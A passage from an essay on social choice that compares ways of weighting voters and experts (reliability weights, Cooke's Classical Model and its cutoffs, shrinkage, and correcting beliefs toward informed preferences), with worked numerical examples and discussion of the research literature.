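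Suppose the five voters in the main example each answer five test questions. The chance that at least one of the four weaker voters gets all five right is about 39%. The formula would give that person an infinite weight, enough to outvote everyone with an imperfect score. A cautious designer would assume that a short perfect record is partly luck. If all values of *p* were equally likely before the test, five right answers out of five would give an estimate of 6/7 for *p* and a weight of 1.79. For very short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a rule that sets the weight at the observed success rate minus one half. This keeps the weights finite but can't take full advantage of one outstanding voter.

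Manfredi proposes having participants write multiple-choice questions about the issue, check each other's questions, and then answer a random selection. Wrong answers lose enough points that guessing gains nothing on average. Manfredi proves that if more reliable people get higher weights, the average vote leans further towards the right answer than under equal voting. This doesn't guarantee a more accurate group decision, because concentrating weight on fewer people also makes the total more variable. Manfredi also assumes that weights track true reliability and doesn't account for attempts to game the test.

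Weights can also come from other people's opinions of a person. Shapley and Grofman suggest that voters could rate each other and combine the ratings in repeated rounds. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, model a judge who estimates each expert's reliability from how often the two agree. In their example, five experts are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. The group is right 82% of the time with equal votes, 90% with ideal weights, and 89.8% with weights set by a judge who is right only 60% of the time.

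Such a poor judge can do so well because agreement with the judge, though noisy, still ranks the experts correctly. The judge underestimates how much better the best expert is than the others, but this changes the outcome only when the other four all disagree with that expert. A judge who is right less than half the time would rank the experts in reverse order.

Several judges can weight experts better than one judge can. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that averaging the judges' weights gives the ideal weights if, for each expert, the geometric mean of the judges' estimates equals the expert's true odds of being right. But averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that the judges share. If they all halve the odds for an expert who is right 65% of the time, they treat that expert as right 48% of the time. The expert's weight falls from 0.62 to −0.07, so the group counts the expert's vote for an option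 as evidence against it. These results come from proofs and simulations without human judges, so they don't show how accurately people recognise competence in each other.

### From right answers to people's own interests

The log-odds weights assume that everyone wants the same thing. Nitzan and Paroush's abstract describes individuals "with identical objectives" but possibly different abilities. The assumption fits cases where preferences are used as evidence, such as residents' votes on whether a river will flood.

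Shapley and Grofman suggest extending the theory to questions without a right answer by defining the correct choice as whatever the majority of an infinitely large population would choose. But then *p* measures how often a person sides with the majority. Someone whose interests always conflict with the majority's, and who understands those interests perfectly, would have a *p* near zero and a large negative weight, so their vote would count against the option that is good for them.

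The weights for claims are calculated differently. McMurray, an economist at Brigham Young University, distinguishes democracy's role in pooling information, when people share interests, from its role in favouring larger groups over smaller ones, when interests conflict. Azrieli (2015), in *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”*, works out which weights maximise total welfare in the second case. Let *a* be what a person would gain on average from option A if they prefer A, and *b* what they would gain on average from B if they prefer B. The person's best weight is *a* + *b*, which measures how much they have at stake. Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula because the model assumes that people vote for whatever is better for them. The later version, *The price of ‘one person, one vote’*, treats differences in information as a separate case, in which the best weights are again the log-odds weights.

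People can also be wrong about their own interests. Suppose someone has 20 units at stake, is equally likely to benefit from either option, and votes for the one that is better for them with probability *p*. Following the vote gains them 20 units if it is right and costs them 20 if it is wrong, so their expected gain is 20(2*p* − 1). That is 12 units at 80% and 6 at 65%. If the vote is all that anyone knows about the person, even a designer who cares equally about everyone should discount it. The person still has 20 units at stake, and the discount reflects ignorance about which option would help them. The designer can reduce that ignorance by looking for more information.

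### Shrinking the report instead of the share

One source of information is what similar people want. If a report about someone's interests is noisy, the designer can move it part of the way towards the average for similar people and then count the result in full. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The standard formula is

estimate = *k* × report + (1 − *k*) × group average,

where *k* is the variance of true values within the group, divided by that variance plus the variance of the reporting error. A perfectly accurate report has a *k* of 1 and stays as it is. If the error variance is three times the variance of true values, *k* is 1/4, and shrinkage cuts the expected squared error to a quarter of what it was.

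Suppose nine residents consider a night bus that would cost each of them 10 units. Six work during the day and value the bus at 5, so they would lose 5 each, or 30 in total. The other three work nights. Careful interviews with similar workers elsewhere found an average value of 24, but these three filled in the survey in a hurry and reported 20, 8 and 4. With *k* at 1/4, their estimates become 23, 20 and 19.

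| Treatment of the three night workers | Their combined net gain | Total for all nine |
|---|---|---|
| Reports at face value | 2 | −28 |
| Reliability weight of 1/4 on their net gains | 0.5 | −29.5 |
| Reports shrunk towards 24, full share | 32 | 2 |

Only shrinkage gets the bus approved. The reliability weight counts the night workers for less because they filled in a survey badly, which doesn't change their need to get home. Weighting them this way has the same effect as shrinking their reported net gains towards zero, which would make sense only if people like them were indifferent to the bus on average.

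Shrinkage can misrepresent people whose reports were accurate. The worker who reported 4 may own a car and mean it, and an estimate of 19 would then be badly wrong. The result also depends on the comparison group. Shrinking the three reports by the same proportion towards the whole town's average of 11.3 would give the night workers a net gain of only 3.5, and the bus proposal would fail. Designers should therefore ask people again where they can, and use group averages only to fill the gap that remains.

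### Noise as a hidden weight

Some methods reduce the influence of erratic people without anyone choosing a weight. One is random utility theory, which Lancsar and Louviere thought might cope with seemingly irrational answers. Its simplest logit version treats everyone's choices as equally noisy. A fuller version multiplies the difference in appeal between two options by a number, λ, that is higher for people who choose more consistently.

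A person's choices reveal only λ times the difference in value between two options, where λ measures how consistently the person picks the better one. Suppose two people both value one option 1 unit more than another. A steady chooser with a λ of 2 picks it 88% of the time, and an erratic chooser with a λ of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A researcher who fits the usual model to each person and treats λ as 1 will report differences of 2 and 0.5. The steady chooser then seems to care four times as much as the erratic one, although they care equally.

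Now suppose the steady person would be 1 unit better off with A, and three erratic people would each be 1 unit better off with B. B wins by 3 to 1 if we add their true values, but A wins by 2 to 1.5 if we add the estimated values.

Dividing each person's coefficients by their own coefficient for cost removes λ, because λ multiplies both. If the steady chooser has a coefficient of 2 for a benefit and 0.2 for each pound of cost, and the erratic chooser has 0.5 and 0.05, both would pay £10 for the benefit. But the ratios become unstable when the cost coefficient is close to zero, as it often is for erratic choosers. Without a common scale such as money, nobody can tell from choices between A and B whether a person who picks A 62% of the time is careless or has a mild preference.

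Ordinary voting has the same problem, even though every ballot counts equally. If these four people voted between A and B many times, A would get 50.3% of the votes despite being worse for three of them, because most of the erratic people's mistakes would help the steady person.

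## Does a cutoff or a graded weight do better where answers can be checked?

Anyone can check a forecast against what happens, so forecasting is a good place to compare cutoffs with graded weights. The Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991, uses both. It weights experts by their past performance and sets some of those weights to zero. Governments and companies have used it for questions such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level.

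### How the Classical Model sets weights

Experts first answer seed questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the example of vaccination rates that an official report will publish the month after the interviews. For each quantity, an expert usually gives three values: one that they think the truth has a 5% chance of being below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values mark off four intervals, which the expert thinks have a 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% chance of containing the truth.

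The calibration score measures how well the true answers fit those probabilities. Let *N* be the number of seed questions, *p*_k the stated probability of interval *k*, and *s*_k the share of true answers that fell in it. The analyst calculates

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s*_k ln(*s*_k / *p*_k),

which is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the p-value of *T*, meaning the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. If there are many seed questions and they are independent, *T* follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives the p-value. With ten questions, an expert who has 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers in the four intervals scores 0.83. An expert who has 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores 0.002, because six of the ten answers fell outside a range that should have caught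 nine.

The information score measures how precise the expert's answers are. For one question it is Σ *p*_k ln(*p*_k / *r*_k), where *r*_k is the fraction of the question's whole range that interval *k* covers, and the analyst averages this over all questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane calculate a score of 1.14 for an expert who states 40, 50 and 60, and 0.55 for one who states 30, 50 and 70. Experts can score highly on information by giving narrow ranges, whether or not the truth falls inside them, so the model multiplies the two scores:

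weight = calibration × information if calibration is at least α, and 0 otherwise.

The analyst rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' probability distributions. Cooke (2016), in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, includes the cutoff α to make honest reporting the best strategy in the long run, but this requirement doesn't determine the value of α. The analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cutoff, scores the resulting average as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff that scores best. Setting α to zero removes the cutoff and leaves only the graded weights.

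These graded weights differ greatly between experts. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that across 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was a geometric mean of 890,000 times the worst expert's. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), an October preprint, reanalyses a panel of eight experts on terrorism and conflict. One expert had a calibration score of 0.083, another had 0.015, and the rest were below 0.001. The optimised cutoff of 0.015 gave the first expert 86% of the weight and the second 14%. Calleo's figures imply that without a cutoff, the other six would have shared less than 0.1%.

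Such steep weights can exaggerate small differences between experts. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same answers to ten seed questions, except that four of one expert's middle values were exactly right. When the true value equals the middle value, the formula counts it in the interval below it, so this expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83. If their information scores were equal, the expert with the four exact values would get less than half the other's weight.

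### One panel with and without the cutoff

Suppose the town from the flood barrier example asks four forecasters how high the river will rise. Each has answered ten seed questions, and each gives a probability distribution for the river's peak, which implies a probability of flooding.

| Forecaster | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight without cutoff | Weight with cutoff | Probability of flood |
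|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 46.9% | 56.9% | 0.10 |
| X | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 35.5% | 43.1% | 0.20 |
| Y | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 17.2% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Z | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.4% | 0% | 0.50 |

Setting the cutoff at X's calibration score removes Y and Z and lowers the combined probability of a flood from 0.19 to 0.14. Nearly all of that change comes from removing Y, because the graded weights had already reduced Z's influence to almost nothing. Equal weights would give 0.30.

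If the town corrects the five residents' beliefs to 0.19, the barrier passes 3 to 2. At 0.14 it fails 2 to 3, and at 0.30 it passes 4 to 1. The outcome depends on how the town weights its forecasters.

The Classical Model aggregates beliefs, not preferences. Its track record can help a designer choose a source of better probabilities for correcting people's beliefs. It can't show that people who forecast badly should have less say over what happens to them, because no seed question with a known answer can measure how much someone minds losing a house.

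The justification for giving an expert zero weight doesn't apply to preferences either. Hanea and Nane point out that an expert with zero weight can still be valuable to a study, and that the remaining experts have usually supplied the same knowledge. Leaving out a forecaster may therefore lose little information, but other people's claims can't replace a resident's, as the barrier vote showed.

### Thirty-three professional studies

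Colson and Cooke analysed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, on subjects including volcanoes, invasive fish and children's health insurance. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They first tested each combined forecast in-sample, meaning on the same seed questions that had set its weights. The score was calibration times information, the same product that sets the experts' weights.

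On this test, optimising the cutoff raised the score in 30 of the 33 studies and left it unchanged in the other three. Going by the published scores, graded weights alone scored about 1.7 times as high as equal weights, and optimising the cutoff roughly doubled that, to 3.36 times (all geometric means). In a study of volcanic hazards on Tristan da Cunha with 18 experts, equal weights scored 0.06, graded weights 0.17 and weights with an optimised cutoff 1.24.

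The best single expert in that study also scored 1.24. In 14 of the 33 studies, the combined forecast had the same calibration and information scores as the best expert, so the cutoff had apparently removed everyone else.

An out-of-sample test uses questions that played no part in setting the weights. The forecasts that clients wanted can rarely be used for this, because the true values may not be known for decades, if ever. Colson and Cooke instead split each study's seed questions in every possible way into a training set, which determined the weights and the cutoff, and a test set. A study with ten seed questions has 1,022 such splits.

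Performance weights did much less well on the test questions. They were worse calibrated than equal weights, reaching only 75% of the equal-weight calibration score when the training set contained 80% of the questions. But their forecasts were about twice as informative once the training set contained at least half of the questions. Colson and Cooke propose an index that multiplies each method's calibration and informativeness scores and compares the products when 80% of the questions are used for training. On this index, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If neither method were better, the probability of performance weights winning in at least 26 studies would be about 0.001.

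Performance weights did better in 22 to 26 studies at every training share from 50% to 90%, so the choice of 80% was not decisive. The choice of score matters more. The index multiplies the same two quantities the model is built to maximise, and the gain came from information. Averaging several experts who disagree produces a wide distribution, so dropping most of them tends to make the result narrower and more informative. Equal weights would have been better for someone who mainly wanted well-calibrated probabilities.

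On Colson and Cooke's index, the results favour graded weights combined with a cutoff over equal weights. The 26 wins also don't show that the cutoff itself helped, because the performance weights in these out-of-sample tests always included an optimised cutoff, and Colson and Cooke did not test graded weights alone on the held-out questions.

### Disputes over testing

The decision analyst Robert Clemen first asked how the model would perform on new questions. In 2008 he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested the forecast on the one he had removed. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. This was not statistically significant, since performance weights would win at least nine about 21% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

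Lin and Cheng used the same kind of test on more studies. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, reports that in 2008 they analyzed 28 studies and found that performance weights did significantly better than equal weights, though worse than they had done in-sample. In 2009 they analyzed 40 studies and found no significant difference between the two.

Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it a 20% chance. After equal numbers of heads and tails, their records are equally good and the combined probability of heads is 50%. Now remove one tail. The remaining tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, so the combined probability of heads becomes

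(4/5) × 0.8 + (1/5) × 0.2 = 0.68.

The test then scores the probability given to the removed tail, which is 0.32 instead of 0.5. Removing a head shifts the forecast the other way. Over ten tosses, this multiplies the likelihood of the correct sequence by (0.32/0.5)^10, or about 0.01, though nothing is wrong with the original 50% forecast.

Cooke also reports that many of Lin and Cheng's scores differ from the published ones, and that he could not identify 6 of their 28 studies. He is defending his own method, but the coin example does show a bias in the test. It also shows how much a single answer can change performance weights. One study of how radioactive material spreads through the air had 23 seed questions. Removing one question, depending on which one, moved one expert's weight from 77% to anywhere between 41% and 100%. Another expert's weight ranged from 0% to 59%.

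Tests that hold out several questions at once have been more favourable to performance weights. Colson and Cooke combined their 33 studies with 40 others from an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, and performance weights did better in 54 of the 73. Calleo points out a bias that may favour performance weights here. If one event affected many of the seed questions, a random division puts some of those questions in both the training set and the test set. Experts who happened to be right about the event will do well on both, even if they are no better calibrated in general. Keeping related questions in the same set would make the test stricter.

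### Graded weights on new questions

Calleo tested the cutoff separately in simulations. Each panel had eight experts and 20 seed questions. In some panels, four experts were miscalibrated because they were biased, overconfident or both, while in the others, two were mildly miscalibrated. Calleo set the weights using the seed questions and then scored the combined forecasts on 40 new questions.

The score was a quantile score rather than calibration times information. It penalises each stated value according to its distance from the truth and is designed to reward honest answers. The table shows average errors relative to equal weights, so lower is better. The ranges cover three levels of dependence between seed questions and two ways of calculating calibration.

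| Weights | Effective number of experts | Error relative to equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8 | 1 |
| Graded, with optimised cutoff | 1.2 to 1.4 | 0.94 to 1.01 |
| Graded, without cutoff | 2.8 to 4.6 | 0.81 to 0.86 |

The effective number of experts is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, so it is 1 if one person has all the weight and 8 if eight experts are weighted equally. With a cutoff, the forecasts relied on one or two experts and were barely better than an equally weighted average. Without a cutoff, errors were 14% to 19% lower than with equal weights.

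When four of the eight experts were miscalibrated and the seed questions were independent, the cutoff reduced the miscalibrated experts' share of the weight from 13.3% to 9.7%. But it also excluded good experts, whose errors would have partly cancelled out, and the forecasts were worse overall. When only two of the eight were miscalibrated, the cutoff raised their share from 11.9% to 16.4%, because it sometimes gave most of the weight to a miscalibrated expert who had scored well by luck.

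Luck strongly affects calibration scores when there are so few seed questions. Cooke considers an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. This severely overconfident expert has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated one on ten questions, and a 24% chance on five. The chance that at least one overconfident expert will outscore the calibrated one is higher when a panel has several of them.

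The cutoff does much better in-sample than on new questions, partly because the analyst chooses the cutoff that scores best on the seed questions. Keeping everyone is one of the options, so optimising can never give a lower in-sample score than that. Some of the improvement comes from finding better experts, and some from finding experts who were lucky on those questions. That luck doesn't carry over to new questions, where the excluded experts' judgments are still missing.

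Colson and Cooke's out-of-sample tests and Calleo's simulations also use different scores. The product of calibration and information can favour a narrow forecast from one or two people, whereas the quantile score penalises a narrow forecast that is far from the truth. The two sets of results therefore don't contradict each other.

Calleo's simulations are the most direct evidence here about the cutoff, and they favour graded weights. But they come from a single preprint and use simulated experts, and the result could reverse in a panel with one good expert and seven very poor ones. Real panels with enough held-out questions would be a better test.

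### Seed questions with a common cause

The calibration score assumes that seed questions are independent, which is often false. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected worldwide surge could push all eight answers above the experts' ranges, and the formula would count this as eight separate mistakes.

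Strongly related questions can make well-calibrated experts score badly. About 5% of perfectly calibrated experts should score below 0.05 by chance. In Calleo's simulations, 14% did so with ten strongly related questions, and 68% did with 100. Calibrated experts who knew little about the particular questions were affected most, because a surprise shared across questions affected more of their answers.

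Calleo's correction reduces the number of questions in the formula to the number of independent questions that would provide the same information. This makes the score a fairer measure of calibration, but it did not improve the simulated forecasts. When the questions were strongly related, half the panel was miscalibrated and no cutoff was used, the correction raised the error relative to equal weights from 0.834 to 0.858. The uncorrected score rated every expert's calibration too low, but this reduced the influence of the worst experts.

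Dependence between questions matters more for a fixed cutoff. Calleo found that 75.1% of the 453 experts in 45 published studies had a calibration score below 0.05. If related questions halved the information in each study, the figure would be 52.5%, and about 100 experts would move above the cutoff. Calleo assumed this halving for every study rather than estimating it for each one. Even with this adjustment, a cutoff of 0.05 would exclude about half of the experts from questions in their own fields.

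For three studies, Calleo estimated the dependence from the data and found that 18 to 21 seed questions provided as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In the terrorism and conflict panel, correcting for this raised the second-best expert's calibration score from 0.015 to 0.079. Other reasonable assumptions about how the questions were related gave 0.043 and 0.017. Whether a fixed cutoff of 0.05 includes this expert therefore depends on the analyst's assumptions. The main correction raised the expert's share of the weight only from 14% to 22%.

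## Can a person's beliefs be corrected while their values are kept?

A panel of forecasters can give the town a better estimate of the probability of a flood, but the residents' votes still reflect their own estimates. To correct the votes, the town has to work out what each resident would have preferred given the better estimate. This is simple if the town knows what each resident stands to lose. On most political questions nobody knows that, so researchers estimate informed preferences from the answers of similar people who know more. This method can change people's values along with their beliefs.

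### Manifest and true preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences are the ones people act on, including any that rest on factual mistakes, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are what the person would want if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi thinks social decisions should depend on true preferences, because we have less duty to help people satisfy unreasonable wants. But he also holds that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good for them, so calling a want irrational means that it conflicts with something the person wants at a deeper level.

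Harsanyi measures social welfare by adding up everyone's utility with equal weights. Bad reasoning affects which preferences go into a person's utility function, but not how much weight that function gets. This is the main theoretical basis for correcting people's beliefs instead of counting them for less.

His proposal also does more than correct beliefs. True preferences exclude the effects of emotions that hinder rational choice, and he leaves out antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy, even if a fully informed person would still have them. A sadist's other preferences still count in full.

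### Replacing the probabilities

Suppose person *i* assigns probability *p*_i(*s*) to each possible state of the world *s*, and gets utility *U*_i(*a*, *s*) if the group chooses option *a* and the state is *s*. The person's expected utility from *a* is

Σ *p*_i(*s*) × *U*_i(*a*, *s*),

summed over all the states. Belief correction replaces *p*_i(*s*) with a better probability *p**(*s*), leaves *U*_i alone, recalculates the total for each option and ranks the options again.

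In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than medicine A. Suppose Ron values recovery at 100 and staying ill at 0, but A requires an injection, which he dislikes enough to subtract 15. He thinks A has a 30% chance of curing him and B an 80% chance, so he expects 15 from A and 80 from B. If the real chances are 90% and 10%, A is worth 75 to him and B only 10. But if he hated injections enough to subtract 85, A would be worth 5, and he would still prefer B after the correction. His doctor can tell him the real probabilities without deciding for him how bad an injection is.

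Harsanyi calls informed preferences theoretical constructs because nobody can observe them directly. He also accepts that nobody can predict the future, so the corrected probabilities have to be reasonable ones based on the best information available. They can still be wrong, and the choice between different reasonable probabilities can decide the outcome, as it did for the flood barrier.

### Estimating informed preferences from surveys

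Few surveys ask people for their probabilities and utilities. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, describes a method, developed by the political scientist Scott Althaus, that does without them:

1. Ask a large sample about their policy preferences, test their political knowledge with factual questions, and record characteristics such as age, income, education, religion and party.
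2. Fit a statistical model that predicts each preference from knowledge and the other characteristics.
3. For each respondent, raise the knowledge score to the maximum, leave everything else as it is, and calculate the new probability that they would support the policy.
4. Average these probabilities across the sample.

If *K* is the knowledge score, *D* a characteristic such as income and *p* the probability of supporting the policy, a simple version of the model is

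log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β*K* + γ*D* + δ(*K* × *D*).

The last term is an interaction, which lets the effect of knowledge vary between people. Learning how a tax works might make rich people less likely to support it and poor people more likely. Without the interaction, knowledge would shift everyone's log-odds of support by the same amount in the model.

The method assumes that uninformed people, if they learned more, would want what informed people with the same characteristics want. It is similar to shrinking the night workers' hurried reports towards the average for similar workers, except that the comparison group is better informed and the prediction usually replaces the original answer completely.

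Being "fully informed" in these studies means answering every test question correctly, which is far less than Harsanyi had in mind. Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes a definition by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge that even includes what people would know after living with the consequences of each choice. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that short knowledge tests are still useful, because people who know a lot about one area of politics usually know a lot about others. Scores on as few as five questions also correlate with interviewers' ratings of how informed people are. These findings support using the tests to rank people by general knowledge, but they don't show that someone with a perfect score knows the facts that matter for a given policy.

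### How much the estimates change

*Uninformed votes* (1996), by the political scientist Larry Bartels, applied this kind of model to the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Individual voters' probabilities of supporting a candidate differed by an average of about ten percentage points from the fully informed estimates. In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels describes actual votes as about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips.

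Some of these differences cancelled out when he added up the votes. The overall results differed from the informed estimates by three points on average. Incumbents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. The winner would have been the same in all six elections.

In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) studied policy questions from US surveys in 1988 and 1992. He concluded that surveys often misrepresent the mix of opinions in a society because knowledge is low and unevenly spread. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that in Althaus's 2003 book, the average change was 12.8 points for individuals and 6.5 points for the public as a whole. Informed opinion was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and the limits of government. The estimates changed most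 for groups that tend to know less about politics, such as poor people and those who had not finished high school.

Voters' knowledge can affect the result in more ways when an election has more parties. Ahlstrom-Vij cites simulations in which informed voting would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones. In one Danish election, doubling voters' knowledge would have almost doubled support for the Conservatives without changing which coalition governed.

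He also applied the method to Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using a 2017 survey with complete answers from 1,467 people. He based the knowledge score on four questions, after dropping two that were too easy. Support for remaining in the EU was 49.4% among these respondents, and the model raised it to 54.5%. The result depends on which characteristics the model holds fixed. The estimate was 55.7% when he left out party and union membership, and 51.9% when he added a measure of authoritarian attitudes.

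All three estimates favour Remain, but the lowest is close to 50%. Ahlstrom-Vij treats the 1,467 respondents as the whole electorate for illustration. As a sample of the country, they would give a margin of error of about 2.6 points, before allowing for uncertainty in the model.

### Two groups with unequal knowledge

Correction can give a different result from both exclusion and weighting when knowledge is unevenly spread. Suppose groups X and Y, with 100 members each, vote on a policy. In X, 20% of members are informed, and 70% of the informed members and 40% of the rest support the policy. In Y, 60% are informed, and 40% of the informed members and 30% of the rest support it.

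| Treatment | X's share of the total weight | Y's share | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| Exclude the uninformed | 25% | 75% | 47.5% |
| Half weight for the uninformed | 42.9% | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| Correct to full information | 50% | 50% | 55% |

Excluding the uninformed leaves 20 members of X and 60 of Y. Informed people in X strongly favour the policy, but X now has only a quarter of the votes, so the policy fails. Giving the uninformed half weight also moves influence from X to Y, and it still counts their answers. No weight between 0 and 1 for the uninformed produces a majority for the policy.

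Correction predicts 70% support among everyone in X and 40% among everyone in Y. Each group still counts for half, so overall support is 55%. The raw vote also gives each group half, but it uses preferences that many people would change if they knew more. Correction is the only one of the four methods that uses informed preferences and keeps each group's share.

The designer could also get 55% by excluding every uninformed person, then giving each informed member of X five votes and each informed member of Y one and two-thirds, so that each group has 100 votes again. In this simple case, correction is equivalent to this reweighting. It restores each group's share by using its informed members to represent its uninformed members, so an uninformed person's own answer has no effect on the result.

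This calculation lets the effect of knowledge differ between X and Y. A logistic model without the interaction would fit a single effect for both groups and estimate support at about 52%.

### Modelled democracy and enlightened preference voting

Ahlstrom-Vij proposes using such estimates to decide elections, which he calls "modelled democracy". Instead of marking a ballot, voters would have a detailed face-to-face interview about their preferences and political knowledge, and the estimated informed preferences would determine the winner. He suggests averaging several reasonable models and not using the method for electorates of fewer than about 1,000. He presents the idea as worth investigating but not ready to adopt.

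The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a very similar system, which he calls enlightened preference voting. Everyone votes, and the system estimates what an electorate with the same demographics would have wanted if fully informed. Brennan considers this a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable (*In defense of epistocracy*, 2022). Ahlstrom-Vij disagrees because epistocracy gives more power to people who know more, whereas he wants to keep everyone's vote and use it to find out what they really prefer.

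Ahlstrom-Vij supports this with what he calls the argument from regret. Suppose a voter supports a policy to cut immigration only because they think it will help the economy, and then learns that it will harm the economy. The voter may well regret this vote more than they would lament a stranger's vote for the same policy. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that this is because the voter acted against their own real preference. If so, governing by informed preferences is still governing by the people's preferences.

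This argument is convincing for a single voter whose mistake is known. It is weaker for a statistical estimate, which doesn't identify anyone's real preference. In the two-group case, the method assigns every uninformed member of X a 70% probability of supporting the policy. About 30% of them would still oppose it, but nobody knows which ones.

The two-group case also supports Brennan's classification if power means influence over the result. In the raw vote, anyone who switches from opposing the policy to supporting it adds half a percentage point to overall support. After correction, an informed member of X who switches adds 2.5 points, an informed member of Y adds 0.8, and an uninformed member of either group adds nothing.

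Leaving out the interaction gives uninformed people some influence, but not always in the direction they intend. If an uninformed member of X switches to supporting the policy, estimated support rises by about 0.2 points. If an uninformed member of Y does so, it falls by about 0.5 points. The switch in Y narrows the gap in support between informed and uninformed people there, which lowers the estimated effect of knowledge and therefore the extra support predicted in X.

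Votes serve both as evidence and as claims, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Brennan are therefore each right about a different one of these roles. Informed people supply nearly all the evidence, but each group's claim counts in proportion to its size. Whether each individual's claim also counts in full depends on how well the group's informed members represent that person.

### When informed people have different values

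Informed people may differ from others in their group in ways that the survey didn't measure. Suppose the informed members of X live near the proposed project and would benefit most from it. Suppose also that learning everything relevant would raise support among the other 80 from 40% to only 50%. Total informed support in X would then be 54%, not 70%. With Y at 40%, overall support would be 47%, and the policy would fail. The model would wrongly show majority support because it gave the other 80 the same interests as the informed members.

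A designer can at least calculate how large this error must be to change the result. The policy has a majority only if more than 57.5% of X's uninformed members would support it once informed. Support among informed and uninformed people in X differs by 30 points, and knowledge must account for more than 17.5 of them. If that seems doubtful, the result is too fragile to use.

Sekhon, in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, studied people who actually became better informed. He used repeated surveys of the same people during election campaigns to compare voters who were similar at the start but later differed in how informed they were. In the United States, the two groups had different voting intentions in September, but by election day there was no significant difference in how they voted. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference persisted.

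The American result suggests that some of the gap Bartels found came from other differences between informed and uninformed voters. But it doesn't show that full information would have had no effect. People may learn much less during one campaign than a model adds when it raises everyone to the maximum score, and Sekhon doesn't claim that American voters choose as they would if perfectly informed. Matching also can't remove differences that nobody measured. Examining what happened when people learned more is still a better test than comparing different people at a single time.

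Sekhon also doubts that anyone can estimate who would have won if the whole electorate had been informed. Candidates, parties and news organisations would have behaved differently, so voters might have faced different choices. Ahlstrom-Vij acknowledges this limitation of existing simulations, and expects that parties under modelled democracy would adapt to informed preferences over time.

He replies to the worry about unmeasured differences by saying that critics should name the missing characteristic so that researchers can add it to the model. He says critics who object only that some unknown bias might exist are demanding a certainty that no electoral system can provide. That is a good answer to someone who demands certainty, but the likely size of the bias matters too. In the referendum estimates, adding one measure of attitudes cut the effect of information from 5.1 points to 2.5.

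### Informed but biased

Raising someone's knowledge score doesn't make them reason more carefully. In a 1988 survey that Bartels describes, most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under the Republican president Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. He reports that such errors are often most common among people who are generally well informed about politics. A model that holds party membership fixed would predict an uninformed Democrat's answer from those of informed Democrats, so it could replace ignorance with a partisan mistake.

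Ahlstrom-Vij doesn't think partisanship among informed people is necessarily a flaw. They may be better at finding politicians and experts who share their basic values, and at rejecting messages that conflict with those values. This could explain why their opinions are more consistent, but they still get facts about inflation wrong.

In *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, Gibbons (2022) answers critics who argue that giving knowledgeable people more power would also give more power to biased people. He points out that psychologists' tests of political knowledge may not identify the people an epistocracy would empower, and that the relationship between knowledge and bias is often more complicated than critics suggest. He also notes that evidence of bias can't by itself show which political system would work better. These replies weaken the general objection, but a designer who wants to correct a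 specific belief still has to check whether high scorers hold the correct one. If they don't, the designer should use a better source, such as an official inflation figure.

### Values that change with beliefs

Some apparent changes in values are only changes in beliefs. The voter in the argument from regret would stop supporting the immigration cut but would care about the economy as much as before. Correction handles such cases well if the designer asks people how much they value outcomes such as jobs and wages, and not only which policy they want.

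Correcting beliefs while keeping values is harder when learning changes what people care about. Suppose a voter expects an immigration cut to bring them an economic gain worth 4 units, when it would actually bring a loss of 4, and also places a value of 6 on having fewer immigrants around. With corrected beliefs and the old values, the voter still supports the cut, by 2 units. But if learning more about immigrants also reduced the second value from 6 to 2, the informed voter would oppose the cut by 2. Replacing the voter's probabilities while keeping their utility function then gives a different answer from Harsanyi's definition of true preferences, which is what the person would want if informed.

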